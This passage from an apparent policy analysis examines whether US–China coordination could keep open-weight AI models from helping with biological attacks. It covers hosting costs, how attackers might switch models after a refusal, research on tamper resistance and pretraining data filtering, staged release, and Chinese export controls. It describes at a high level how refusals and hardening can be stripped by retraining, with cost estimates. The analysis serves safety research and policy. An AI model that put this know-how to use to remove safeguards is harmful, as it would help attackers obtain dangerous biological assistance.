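The comparisons also depend on how the testers ran the models. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models without filters, because users would normally get them that way. The gap in scores is real for those users, but some of it comes from publishing the weights, and better refusal training in China wouldn't remove that part.

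### Hardware, money and exposure

Someone can use an open model through the developer's own app or service, through another company that hosts it, or by running a private copy. These options take very different amounts of effort.

The first two take little more than opening an account, and switching may save money. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at about half that of leading American models. Safeguards can differ between hosts of the same model, though. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two ways of using Moonshot's larger and newer Kimi K3, and found a filter in front of the model on Moonshot's own service but none on the outside host. Earlier reports that K3 had no biology safeguards may therefore not hold for Moonshot's service, although having a filter doesn't show how much biology it covers.

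A private copy of Kimi K3 is much harder to run. Moonshot publishes the model's 2.8 trillion parameters at roughly half a byte each, so the weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes. NVIDIA lists its H100 and H200 data-centre chips as the supported hardware for the smaller Kimi K2.5. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten would barely hold K3's weights, and in practice the user would want two servers with eight chips each.

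Very few individuals own hardware like that, but people can rent it. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, sixteen chips would cost $48 an hour, or $4,800 for a hundred hours. That would deter someone who is merely curious, but not a determined person with savings, let alone an organisation.

An attacker may not need the largest model either. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to GuidePoint Security, roughly a quarter as many as K3. Yet it scored slightly higher than K3 on the virology and dangerous-pathogen tests in Reflection AI's comparison. In the format CAISI used, it fits on one eight-chip server. K3's size therefore does less to stop attackers than it appears to, and it will do even less if developers keep fitting the same ability into smaller models.

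The user must also know how to set up the model and, to get past its built-in refusals, either alter it or find an already altered copy. How hard that is depends on how well safeguards can last in published weights.

Exposure may be a bigger drawback for an attacker than any of these. Developers of closed models monitor accounts, so an attacker who tries several services gives each one a chance to notice. If that chance were one in five at each service (an invented figure), an attacker who tried four would have about a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of being noticed by at least one. Someone who goes straight to a private copy of an open model avoids this risk. Whoever runs the model has to do the logging and monitoring, as eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out, and an attacker has no reason to do either.

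An attacker who is refused learns that the service has recognised the request, and may switch to a model that nobody is monitoring. Developers could refuse and quietly pass the account to a human reviewer, but they would learn nothing more once the person left. If all the convenient services were equally strict, more attackers might stay on services where they could be monitored, or they might all move to private copies of open models. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

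Screening by companies that host open models seems promising, since they serve the many people who can't run a large model themselves. Screening tools already exist. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small classifier that screens text and images using rules written in plain language. Quan and colleagues built a specialised filter that checks requests before they reach a model. It cut their measure of risk to 0.5 per cent or less for all 32 models without much loss on harmless requests. They tested it only on the kind of task it was built for, so it wouldn't replace a general biology filter.

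American and Chinese hosts could adopt such filters without changing any model or revealing how they trained one. The filters would not affect private copies, but an attacker switching to an open model would need a server to run it on, rather than just an email address to sign up with a host.

### What people do after a refusal

This argument depends most on whether refused attackers give up, persist or switch to another model, and there is little published evidence on that. The clearest examples of switching involve legitimate users. Andrew Ng's team and Hugging Face both turned to open Chinese models for security work after American ones refused. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

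Both cases suggest that capable and motivated people switch models quickly. But Hugging Face runs the world's main library of open models, and Ng is one of the best-known AI researchers, so it would be surprising if they had found switching difficult.

The nearest thing to evidence about attackers comes from a consultant at GuidePoint Security, who said that within days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could adapt it for hacking. His account doesn't show that they used the model, and his company sells security services. Criminal hackers are also used to swapping software, while a person planning a biological attack may have no similar community to learn from.

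Developers' threat reports alone can't show how much a refusal hinders an attacker who can switch models. Anthropic's bans on suspicious accounts are evidence that people tried to misuse its models, but the company usually can't tell whether they then gave up or downloaded another model, because an account abandoned after a refusal looks the same in both cases.

Court records could fill the gap when investigators seize a suspect's devices, but they would be a biased sample because police are more likely to catch people who used services that keep logs. If most known cases involved closed models, that might be because attackers prefer them or because attackers who use private copies of open models are harder to find.

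Developers could at least publish how many users return with a similar request after a refusal, and how long they keep trying. These figures would partly test the hypothesis behind OpenAI's safeguards, which is that an attacker needs repeated, tailored help. If most suspicious users stopped after one or two refusals, the case for strict refusals on every convenient service would be stronger, even if no one knew where each user went next.

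### Novices, trained individuals and organised groups

A single figure for how much a refusal hinders attackers would be misleading, because the same obstacle can stop one person and delay another by an afternoon.

Novices can easily find another app, but most can't run a private copy of a large model. Coordination that covered the Chinese apps and the main hosts would therefore affect them the most. They also lose the most by moving to a weaker model, because they can't tell good advice from bad and might follow a mistake for months. But novices in a laboratory trial did no better with mid-2025 models than without them, so stopping a novice probably prevents less harm than stopping someone with training. Novices still matter because there are so many of them, and better models may make more of them dangerous.

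A trained biologist working alone is harder to deter, because they can check a model's advice against the literature, get by with a weaker model, and ask narrower questions. They can probably afford a hosted service, and they can learn to run a private copy. But a biologist usually has a reputation, a job and colleagues, so an account ban or a report to the police is a serious threat. A biologist at a reputable institution may not need to switch models, because the vetted access that developers offer scientists would give a malicious insider more help than the public gets. The institution's oversight of its approved users may do more to stop such an attacker than the refusals that the public gets.

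Coordination would still make misuse somewhat harder for lone biologists by removing the easiest alternatives, leaving them to choose between a monitored service and a technical project outside their field. Some would manage the project, but because each of them is more dangerous than a novice, even a modest reduction in their number could matter a good deal.

Organised groups can pay for servers and recruit an engineer. A state programme could also train a model on its own data, and wouldn't want its questions on an American or a Chinese company's servers anyway. For such a group, a refusal might add a few weeks of one person's work and the cost of renting servers. The group would face a more serious obstacle if it needed an ability that no published model has.

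## Whether safeguards can last in weights anyone can download

Sceptics argue that open Chinese models will remain the weakest link because anyone who downloads one can undo whatever its developer did to make it safe. This is much truer of some safeguards than of others.

### Refusal training

People who download a model can remove its refusal training cheaply, because that training changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place.

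Refusals can also disappear by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to their own work, and standard tests often missed the change. A hospital that retrained an open model on its own records could make it less cautious without knowing it.

The easiest US–China commitment to make would be on refusal training. Developers would promise that each unaltered model reaches a minimum score on a test such as BioTIER. But the promise would not stop attackers who can alter the model.

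### Training meant to resist alteration

Researchers have tried several ways to make safeguards harder to remove. Some simulate tampering during training and teach the model to keep refusing afterwards. Others use circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activations when it processes harmful material, so it can't answer coherently. Unlearning methods are meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model.

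The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small update to the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. An inventor may try only a few attacks, while a real attacker can keep adjusting one until it works.

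Hossain and colleagues therefore built a common test. They took 21 open-weight models, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened in different ways, and tried nine kinds of tampering on each, searching through many settings. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use. At least one attack worked on each model. After tampering, all 21 scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

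Those models had at most 8 billion parameters, though some further tests went up to 70 billion. The scale also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. Even so, none of the five hardened versions held up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and says there is still little research on safety tools made specifically for open weights.

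A promise to use one of these methods would therefore be worth very little. Washington and Beijing could instead require independent testers to attack each model before its release, and Hossain and colleagues have made their software for this public. But if a model had to withstand the attacks to be released, and no model can, the rule would in practice ban publishing any model with dangerous abilities. Negotiators might want that ban, but they should know they are agreeing to it. A smaller commitment would be to fund joint research and publish the test results.

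### Keeping the knowledge out

An attacker who removes an ordinary model's refusals gets access to knowledge the model already has. If the developer filtered that knowledge out of the pretraining data, the attacker has to teach it to the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test of this in biology, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For the filtered models, they first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which were fewer than 10 per cent of the total. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents, many of which were probably harmless. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The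 filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test to see what the models had learned. It covers knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that models could guess and added a version that hid the list of answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

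O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. The hospital in the earlier example would therefore be much less likely to undo this safeguard by accident.

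The filter is still cheap to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that it would take less than $100 of computing, provided the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps is not very much, and think the text may be the bigger obstacle. The harmless documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That would hinder novices most. A trained biologist could gather the text more easily, but would also have less need for the knowledge the filter removed.

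*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that some of the difference O'Brien and colleagues measured may come from how the models' parameters happened to be arranged, rather than from missing knowledge. If that is right, a developer can't show that a model is hard to retrain just by showing that its training data was clean, and somebody has to try retraining it.

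### Larger models and stronger methods

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so it matters a great deal whether filtering works better or worse as models grow.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a model can learn from a few sentences in an otherwise harmless document. (GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English text.) They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. Token filtering left their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents left it only as poor as an unfiltered model trained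 with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both effects grew with the size of the model.

But a model that starts with less knowledge can still be quick to train. In *DETER*, by Glarou and Jaggi (2026), which also used medicine, filtering whole documents became slightly easier to undo as the models grew from 113 million to 1 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite when they removed virus proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Undoing the filter cost more in larger models, but still less than $80 in the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

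None of these experiments used a model close to the size of Kimi K3. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter in a model that large would take about $40,000 of computing. That would stop most individuals but not a well-funded group. The cost would be lower if larger models need fewer training examples. Because computing gets cheaper and a published model doesn't change, any cost barrier of this kind shrinks after release.

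Glarou and Jaggi got much better results by adding active suppression to filtering. Every 50 steps, they ran one step of training in reverse on a sample of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. Higher figures in the three middle columns mean a model gave correct answers a lower probability than an unfiltered model did.

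| Method | Loss in medicine | Loss in biology | Loss in general knowledge | Retraining needed to undo it (document filtering = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 20.4 |

The unlearned model showed the least medical knowledge before anyone tampered with it, yet it was almost as easy to retrain as one with document filtering alone, so testing only the unaltered models would have ranked the methods wrongly. Suppression made retraining about 20 times as demanding, and its advantage grew with model size. But undoing it still took only about 2 million tokens of medical text, roughly one ten-thousandth of the amount used to train the model.

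### The cost to ordinary biology

The same table shows roughly how filtering affects neighbouring subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered documents, biology declined about a third as much as medicine, and about a seventh as much when they added suppression. General knowledge hardly declined. Rathi and Radford also found a slight loss in biology and none in more distant subjects.

These experiments removed medicine from the training data and tested biology. Dangerous virology is more closely related to vaccine research and diagnostic testing, so filtering it out could cause a considerably larger loss in those fields. Many of the scientists affected would be those whom refusals already block. Anthropic can exempt a vetted virologist from the filters on its service, but a gap in the training data affects every user of the model.

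A narrower filter would do less harm to research but let more dangerous material through. Better classifiers would reduce that trade-off, and O'Brien and colleagues consider improving them a tractable engineering problem. They also acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

### Supplying the missing knowledge later

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking to the filter largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when they also retrained the model.

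This limits what filtering can do for models that search the web or work through a collection of documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. That is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a novice who has found 50 papers and can't tell which matter, since a good general model could sort and explain them. Filtering probably works best for knowledge that is hard to find or spread across many sources, and worst for what one well-known paper explains clearly.

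Developers can also use this weakness to help legitimate scientists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could filter the model's training data, then let trusted users connect the model to a restricted database.

### What a filtering agreement would involve

A commitment to filter training data would start with a list of subjects to leave out. If the list named broad areas of research, it would be less sensitive than a list of forbidden requests, but the documents and search terms behind it would still need protection. Both countries would also have to filter text in English and Chinese, because filtering only one language would leave material on those subjects in the other. Each country could reasonably take the lead on text in its own language.

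The filter would have to cover more than web text. A developer that trains on another model's answers could reintroduce the removed knowledge, and one that builds on an older, unfiltered model would start with that knowledge already in the weights.

Nobody can read a model's training data off its weights, so neither government could directly confirm that the other's companies had filtered anything. But testers could check whether the finished model lacks the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove, and measure how much retraining would restore that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that some leading developers said they filtered harmful content, but none explained exactly what they removed or how well it worked. Publishing that information would be a sensible first commitment, and American companies could make it without waiting for China.

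A filter agreed between the US and China could also lend respectability to filtering for political reasons. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use safety methods, points out that whoever controls the filter can remove any information they don't want a model to have. If filtering changes widely used public data, it can also affect models whose developers never chose it. To avoid legitimizing political filtering, the US government would need to confine the joint filter to a few areas of biology and let independent scientists inspect what it removes.

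Despite these problems, filtering training data is the most promising of the methods that work inside published weights. It takes little computing, and developers train new models regularly anyway. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes it as more robust than changes made after training, though it calls the whole field immature. Filtering could plausibly mean that getting dangerous biological help from an open model requires specialist data and a good deal more computing, but it can't yet stop a competent group that has both.

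### Withholding, staging and hosting

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by not publishing the weights of their most dangerous models, since attackers can't retrain a model they don't have. This fails if somebody steals the weights, if a rival publishes an equally capable model, or if the developer's own service is poorly guarded. Withholding weights also does far more harm than filtering to a developer that competes by being open, so rivals in both countries would need to use the same threshold for withholding them.

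A developer might reduce that drawback by publishing a less dangerous version. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with separate, removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. During training, text on virology always updated the virology module and only sometimes the rest of the model, so most of the specialist knowledge collected in that module. With the module switched off, the model performed much like one trained on data with virology filtered out.

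A company using this method could publish the model without its virology module and offer the full version to vetted biologists through a closed service. This would need only one training run, instead of one for each separately filtered model. In their main tests, Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover part of it. The published version would have roughly the same weaknesses as a filtered model, but scientists who need virology would lose less.

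Staged release means giving more people access as evidence of safety builds up. A developer might run the model as a closed service for some months, then let selected laboratories study the weights, and finally publish them. In an opinion piece for Transformer, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that some weights might be available only to verified users with approved purposes, much as some medical databases are now.

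Restricted sharing becomes riskier with each recipient. If each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten recipients and 63 per cent with a hundred. A staged release also needs a decision at each stage about whether to continue. If the weights come out on a fixed date whatever the testers find, staging only delays the danger. A US–China agreement would therefore have to specify which findings stop a release and who can see them before the weights are public.

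Companies that run open models for customers can filter requests, and sites that distribute weights could refuse to host copies advertised as having their safeguards removed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that Hugging Face hosted thousands of such copies, including hundreds based on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Taking down altered models would make them harder for casual users to find, but it wouldn't remove copies people already have, and some researchers use them for legitimate tests. Under a US–China commitment, each government could ask the sites in its own country to follow the same rule.

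### Models that are already public

None of these measures can affect a model that is already public. So O, the help available from the best open model with its refusals removed, can only stay level or rise.

Suppose O is 6 today, and the next leading open model would be worth 9 to an attacker if its developer relied on refusals alone. Filtering might reduce that to 7, even after the attacker had retrained the model as far as they could afford. A much better filter might reduce it to 4, but the attacker would then use the old model and get 6. With these invented numbers, no safeguard on the new model can reduce what the attacker gets by more than 3.

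An old model stops being an attacker's best option when a newer one gives more help, even after allowing for the work of getting past the newer model's safeguards. Copies of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B will always exist, but developers kept publishing better models, so someone who can use a 2026 model has little reason to want one. If an agreement kept dangerous abilities out of later releases, the open models of 2026 would remain an attacker's best option for much longer.

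Old models may never become obsolete for some purposes. If an old model already gives an attacker all the advice they can use on a known weapon, a better model adds nothing, and safeguards on the better model do not protect anyone from that attack. Physical controls such as synthesis screening matter more in such cases.

Old models can also become more useful without any change to their weights. People can connect them to better search tools, give them newer papers, or run them on cheaper hardware. An agreement that froze the release of new weights would therefore slow the growth in what attackers can do, but wouldn't stop it.

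Some of the measures also take effect sooner than others. A developer can withhold any unpublished model, and can strengthen refusals shortly before release. Developers have to filter training data before training begins, so a filtering agreement signed today would miss every model already in training. If one of those models turned out to be dangerous, withholding its weights would be the only reliable way to keep it from attackers.

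## Whether Chinese developers and Beijing will raise their safeguards

Only a model's developer can filter its training data or decide not to publish its weights. Making future open models safer therefore depends mostly on companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and on the government that regulates them. Supporters of coordination think shared norms could change how those companies behave. During 2026 several Chinese developers became more careful about hacking, but there is much less evidence of similar care in biology.

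### What developers changed in 2026

Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in the first half of November 2026, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. In August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

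Ding and Anderson connect these changes with a government proposal, published in October, to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. But some of the changes came before the proposal. Z.ai acted two months earlier, and Alibaba had kept its best model closed by April. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, published in July, Graham Webster attributes Alibaba's decision to company strategy, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing their weights. However, the Commerce Ministry had reportedly been discussing limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July, so developers may have known roughly what was coming.

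The method Tencent and Moonshot used to reduce their models' abilities matters as much as their reasons, because the effect of leaving hacking material out of the training data would last longer in published weights than that of refusal training. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material balances cost and effectiveness well, though no method eliminates the risk. Ding and Anderson's article doesn't establish which method either company used.

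It also describes no comparable reduction in biological ability. The closest thing is a remark by Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", will reach a level at which people could do real harm with them. That is encouraging, since Yao is in a position to act on it, but "soon" suggests that he doesn't yet see biology as a current problem. A developer might also have strengthened its biological safeguards without announcing it. Moonshot's own service had a filter in front of Kimi K3, for example, and GLM-5.2 refused about a third of the dangerous requests in BioTIER. Running BioTIER on Hy4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 would show whether the new caution extends to biology.

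Developers have obvious reasons to deal with hacking first. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Such attacks happen often, victims notice them, and Chinese companies and ministries could be among the victims. There is no publicly known biological attack of this kind. If Chinese developers respond mainly to visible harm, they may strengthen biological safeguards only after an attack, much as China rewrote its gene-editing rules after He Jiankui's experiment.

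### Chinese frameworks that already cover biology

Chinese experts recognised without prompting from American negotiators that AI might help with biological weapons. Shanghai AI Lab wrote its risk framework, which covers biological and chemical risks, with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. But the framework is voluntary, and neither organisation can stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from publishing a model.

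Beijing has advised developers since 2024 to filter their pretraining data by leaving out sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The advice appeared in the original version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Version 2.0 came out in September 2025, and a later edition still lists categories of risk and recommends technical and managerial measures for each. But developers face no penalty under the framework for ignoring the filtering advice, and few publish enough about their data for outsiders to tell whether they follow it.

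China's Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services, which a national standards committee issued in February 2024, state that a service for the Chinese public should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. BioTIER has much the same design. The Chinese questions mostly concern political and social content, but the regulator already makes companies measure their refusals and could add a section on biology to the existing test.

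These political refusals also illustrate the sceptics' main point, that safeguards don't last in weights anyone can download. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and published the altered model. Beijing cares a great deal about those refusals and has real power over DeepSeek, but it couldn't prevent this. Adding biology to the requirements would mostly improve safeguards in Chinese apps and hosted services.

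In early November, an official at China's main economic planning agency said the agency was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, and wanted security built into the development process. If those standards cover what developers do before training, they could affect open models in a way that tests of a finished service can't.

### The draft export controls of 16 October

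China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), usually called Announcement 48 in English, the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies: 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. They would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26.

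The part that matters most for open models is a licence requirement for the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by an American law firm, gives three thresholds, and meeting any one of them would be enough:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic, to train the model.
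- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk (2026) reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the computing threshold, and that the largest had used only about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. But size is a poor guide to biological danger, since the much smaller GLM-5.2 did at least as well as Kimi K3 on virology. A developer could also design a model to stay just under the threshold.

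The top-ten threshold could catch smaller models, but the draft does not specify whose rankings would count. ChinaTalk points out that the possible categories include customer usage, training efficiency and safety, so a developer might need a licence because its model ranked among the ten safest in the world.

The controls would exempt technology that is already public, so Kimi K3's weights would stay available. They would also exempt foreigners' use of a restricted model through an app, website or API. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, but the terms would be easier if the servers belonged to the Chinese company's own cloud service.

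Publishing a new model's weights would fall under the licence rules, but with "automatic authorisation". IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the commerce ministry's explanation that a company could basically export as soon as it filed. If so, the controls would hardly delay the next powerful open model. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks it is unclear how the process would work in practice. Colville expects that the paperwork could delay or prevent Chinese companies' work with foreign cloud providers.

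Even automatic authorisation would require a developer to contact the government before publishing weights. The draft does not yet require the developer to show that it has tested the model's biological abilities, but officials could add that question to the form. The authorisation step could be the most useful part of the proposal for biological safety, because it creates a checkpoint just before the release becomes irreversible.

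The rules were probably still not final in early December. Consultation closed on 15 November, and two days later Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state newspaper editorial defending the controls, still described the additions as proposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also described them as proposed on 3 December, although the law firm may have written it during the consultation. One part has been in force since 16 October, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies and state who will receive them and for what purpose. The registration form also covers exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

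ChinaTalk notes that the delay gives companies a reason to rush out models that would otherwise need a licence, because weights published before the rules take effect would be exempt.

### Biology in the draft

Biology appears in the draft, but not among the AI entries that Akin summarises, which cover malicious code, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and attacks on critical infrastructure. A model could be excellent at helping someone make a pathogen and still need no licence if it stayed below the general thresholds.

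The biomedicine entries would ban exports of some gain-of-function techniques, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties by altering its genes or by growing it repeatedly under conditions that favour particular changes. According to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), the exemptions for drug companies' platforms and products would not cover these techniques. MOFCOM's stated reason is that pathogen technology directly affects human health and national biosecurity, and that a ban would help protect all of humanity.

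Beijing is thus willing to restrict dangerous biological knowledge on safety grounds, even where a company might profit from selling it, but it hasn't applied the same reasoning to AI models that could explain that knowledge. An additional entry for AI systems that give significant help with dangerous pathogen work would formally close the gap. But the entry would have to override the automatic authorisation for open releases, or a developer could still publish such a model by filing a form.

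### Why Beijing is tightening its rules

If Beijing is copying American practice, that gives supporters of coordination some evidence that norms spread between countries. The computing threshold looks copied. ChinaTalk notes that the same figure, 10²⁶ operations, appears in a 2023 executive order by Joe Biden and in a California safety law, and the ministry says it consulted international practice. American restrictions on cyber-capable models also came first. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release in April, and in June the US Commerce Department briefly put controls on the company's latest products because of their hacking ability, according to FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank.

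But Biden's order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Akin's list has no equivalent, so if the ministries did use American rules as a template, they left out the biological threshold.

State security explains the outright prohibitions better than imitation does. The prohibitions cover tools for attacking government and defence systems, AI agents designed for use in such systems, and models trained on what China classifies as core data. FDD sees growing concern in Beijing about cyber abilities, which is in tension with a strategy of spreading open models as widely as possible. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hackers in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. A government with that view wants to keep them from foreigners rather than from everyone.

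ChinaTalk considers the controls on the largest models mainly a way to protect intellectual property. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese regulators later had the deal reversed. Under the new rules, a similar sale would need an export licence. But this explanation fits poorly with the treatment of open releases. Publishing a model's weights gives it to every competitor, and a ministry mainly worried about protecting the model would be unlikely to approve that on filing.

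That exemption makes more sense as commercial and diplomatic policy. Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their models, but gained users and trust abroad. In July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about AI's pace (The Wire China, 2026). Individual companies may decide differently, because a developer whose model is good enough to sell has less reason to give it away. That probably explains Alibaba's decision better than any safety concern does.

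The draft probably reflects several of these motives, which have different implications for biology. A commercial motive keeps weights private only while selling access earns more than publishing them. Protecting intellectual property might also reduce open releases as a side effect. State security is a more hopeful motive, because an epidemic that began in China would threaten the state. ChinaTalk writes in its article on biological risk that Xi does not want a second Covid to come out of China, and that the country's Biosecurity Law already gives the authorities some powers to act. American examples might influence how Beijing writes a rule on biology, but Beijing would probably need a domestic reason to write one.

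The events of 2026 therefore partly support the norms argument. Chinese developers changed their products within months, which contradicts the idea that they never will. But American restrictions, cyberattacks, government pressure and commercial interest all gave them reasons to change at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the change came from foreign norms.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

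The first official US–China talks on the dangers of advanced AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

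Two years passed before Trump and Xi agreed, in Beijing in May 2026, to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* how relations then got worse again. After Kimi K3's release, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of double standards. A Chinese security database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

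At a summit in Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to continue their dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, expected the channel to deal with events such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems or an attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo said that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

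On 10 November, Bessent went further than the September agreement. He said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Knight and Singer recommended something similar, and the exchange could easily include biology, since testers in both countries already ask models biological questions.

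Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, Washington had announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing had threatened to retaliate. The Chinese account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. But The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the scope of the incident channel was still unclear.

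The most specific result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no AI should launch a major military action on its own. He also said that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

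None of these reports of the September and November meetings mentions biological safeguards. Officials may have discussed them in private, or may plan to include them under testing, but there is no public evidence that either government has put them on the agenda. If the incident channel works as VOA's experts describe, it would suit biology badly, because investigators might need months to work out that an outbreak was deliberate, and longer to connect it with a model. It would be more useful for each government to warn the other when a test first shows that one of its companies' models can give significant help with a biological weapon.

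### Unofficial talks

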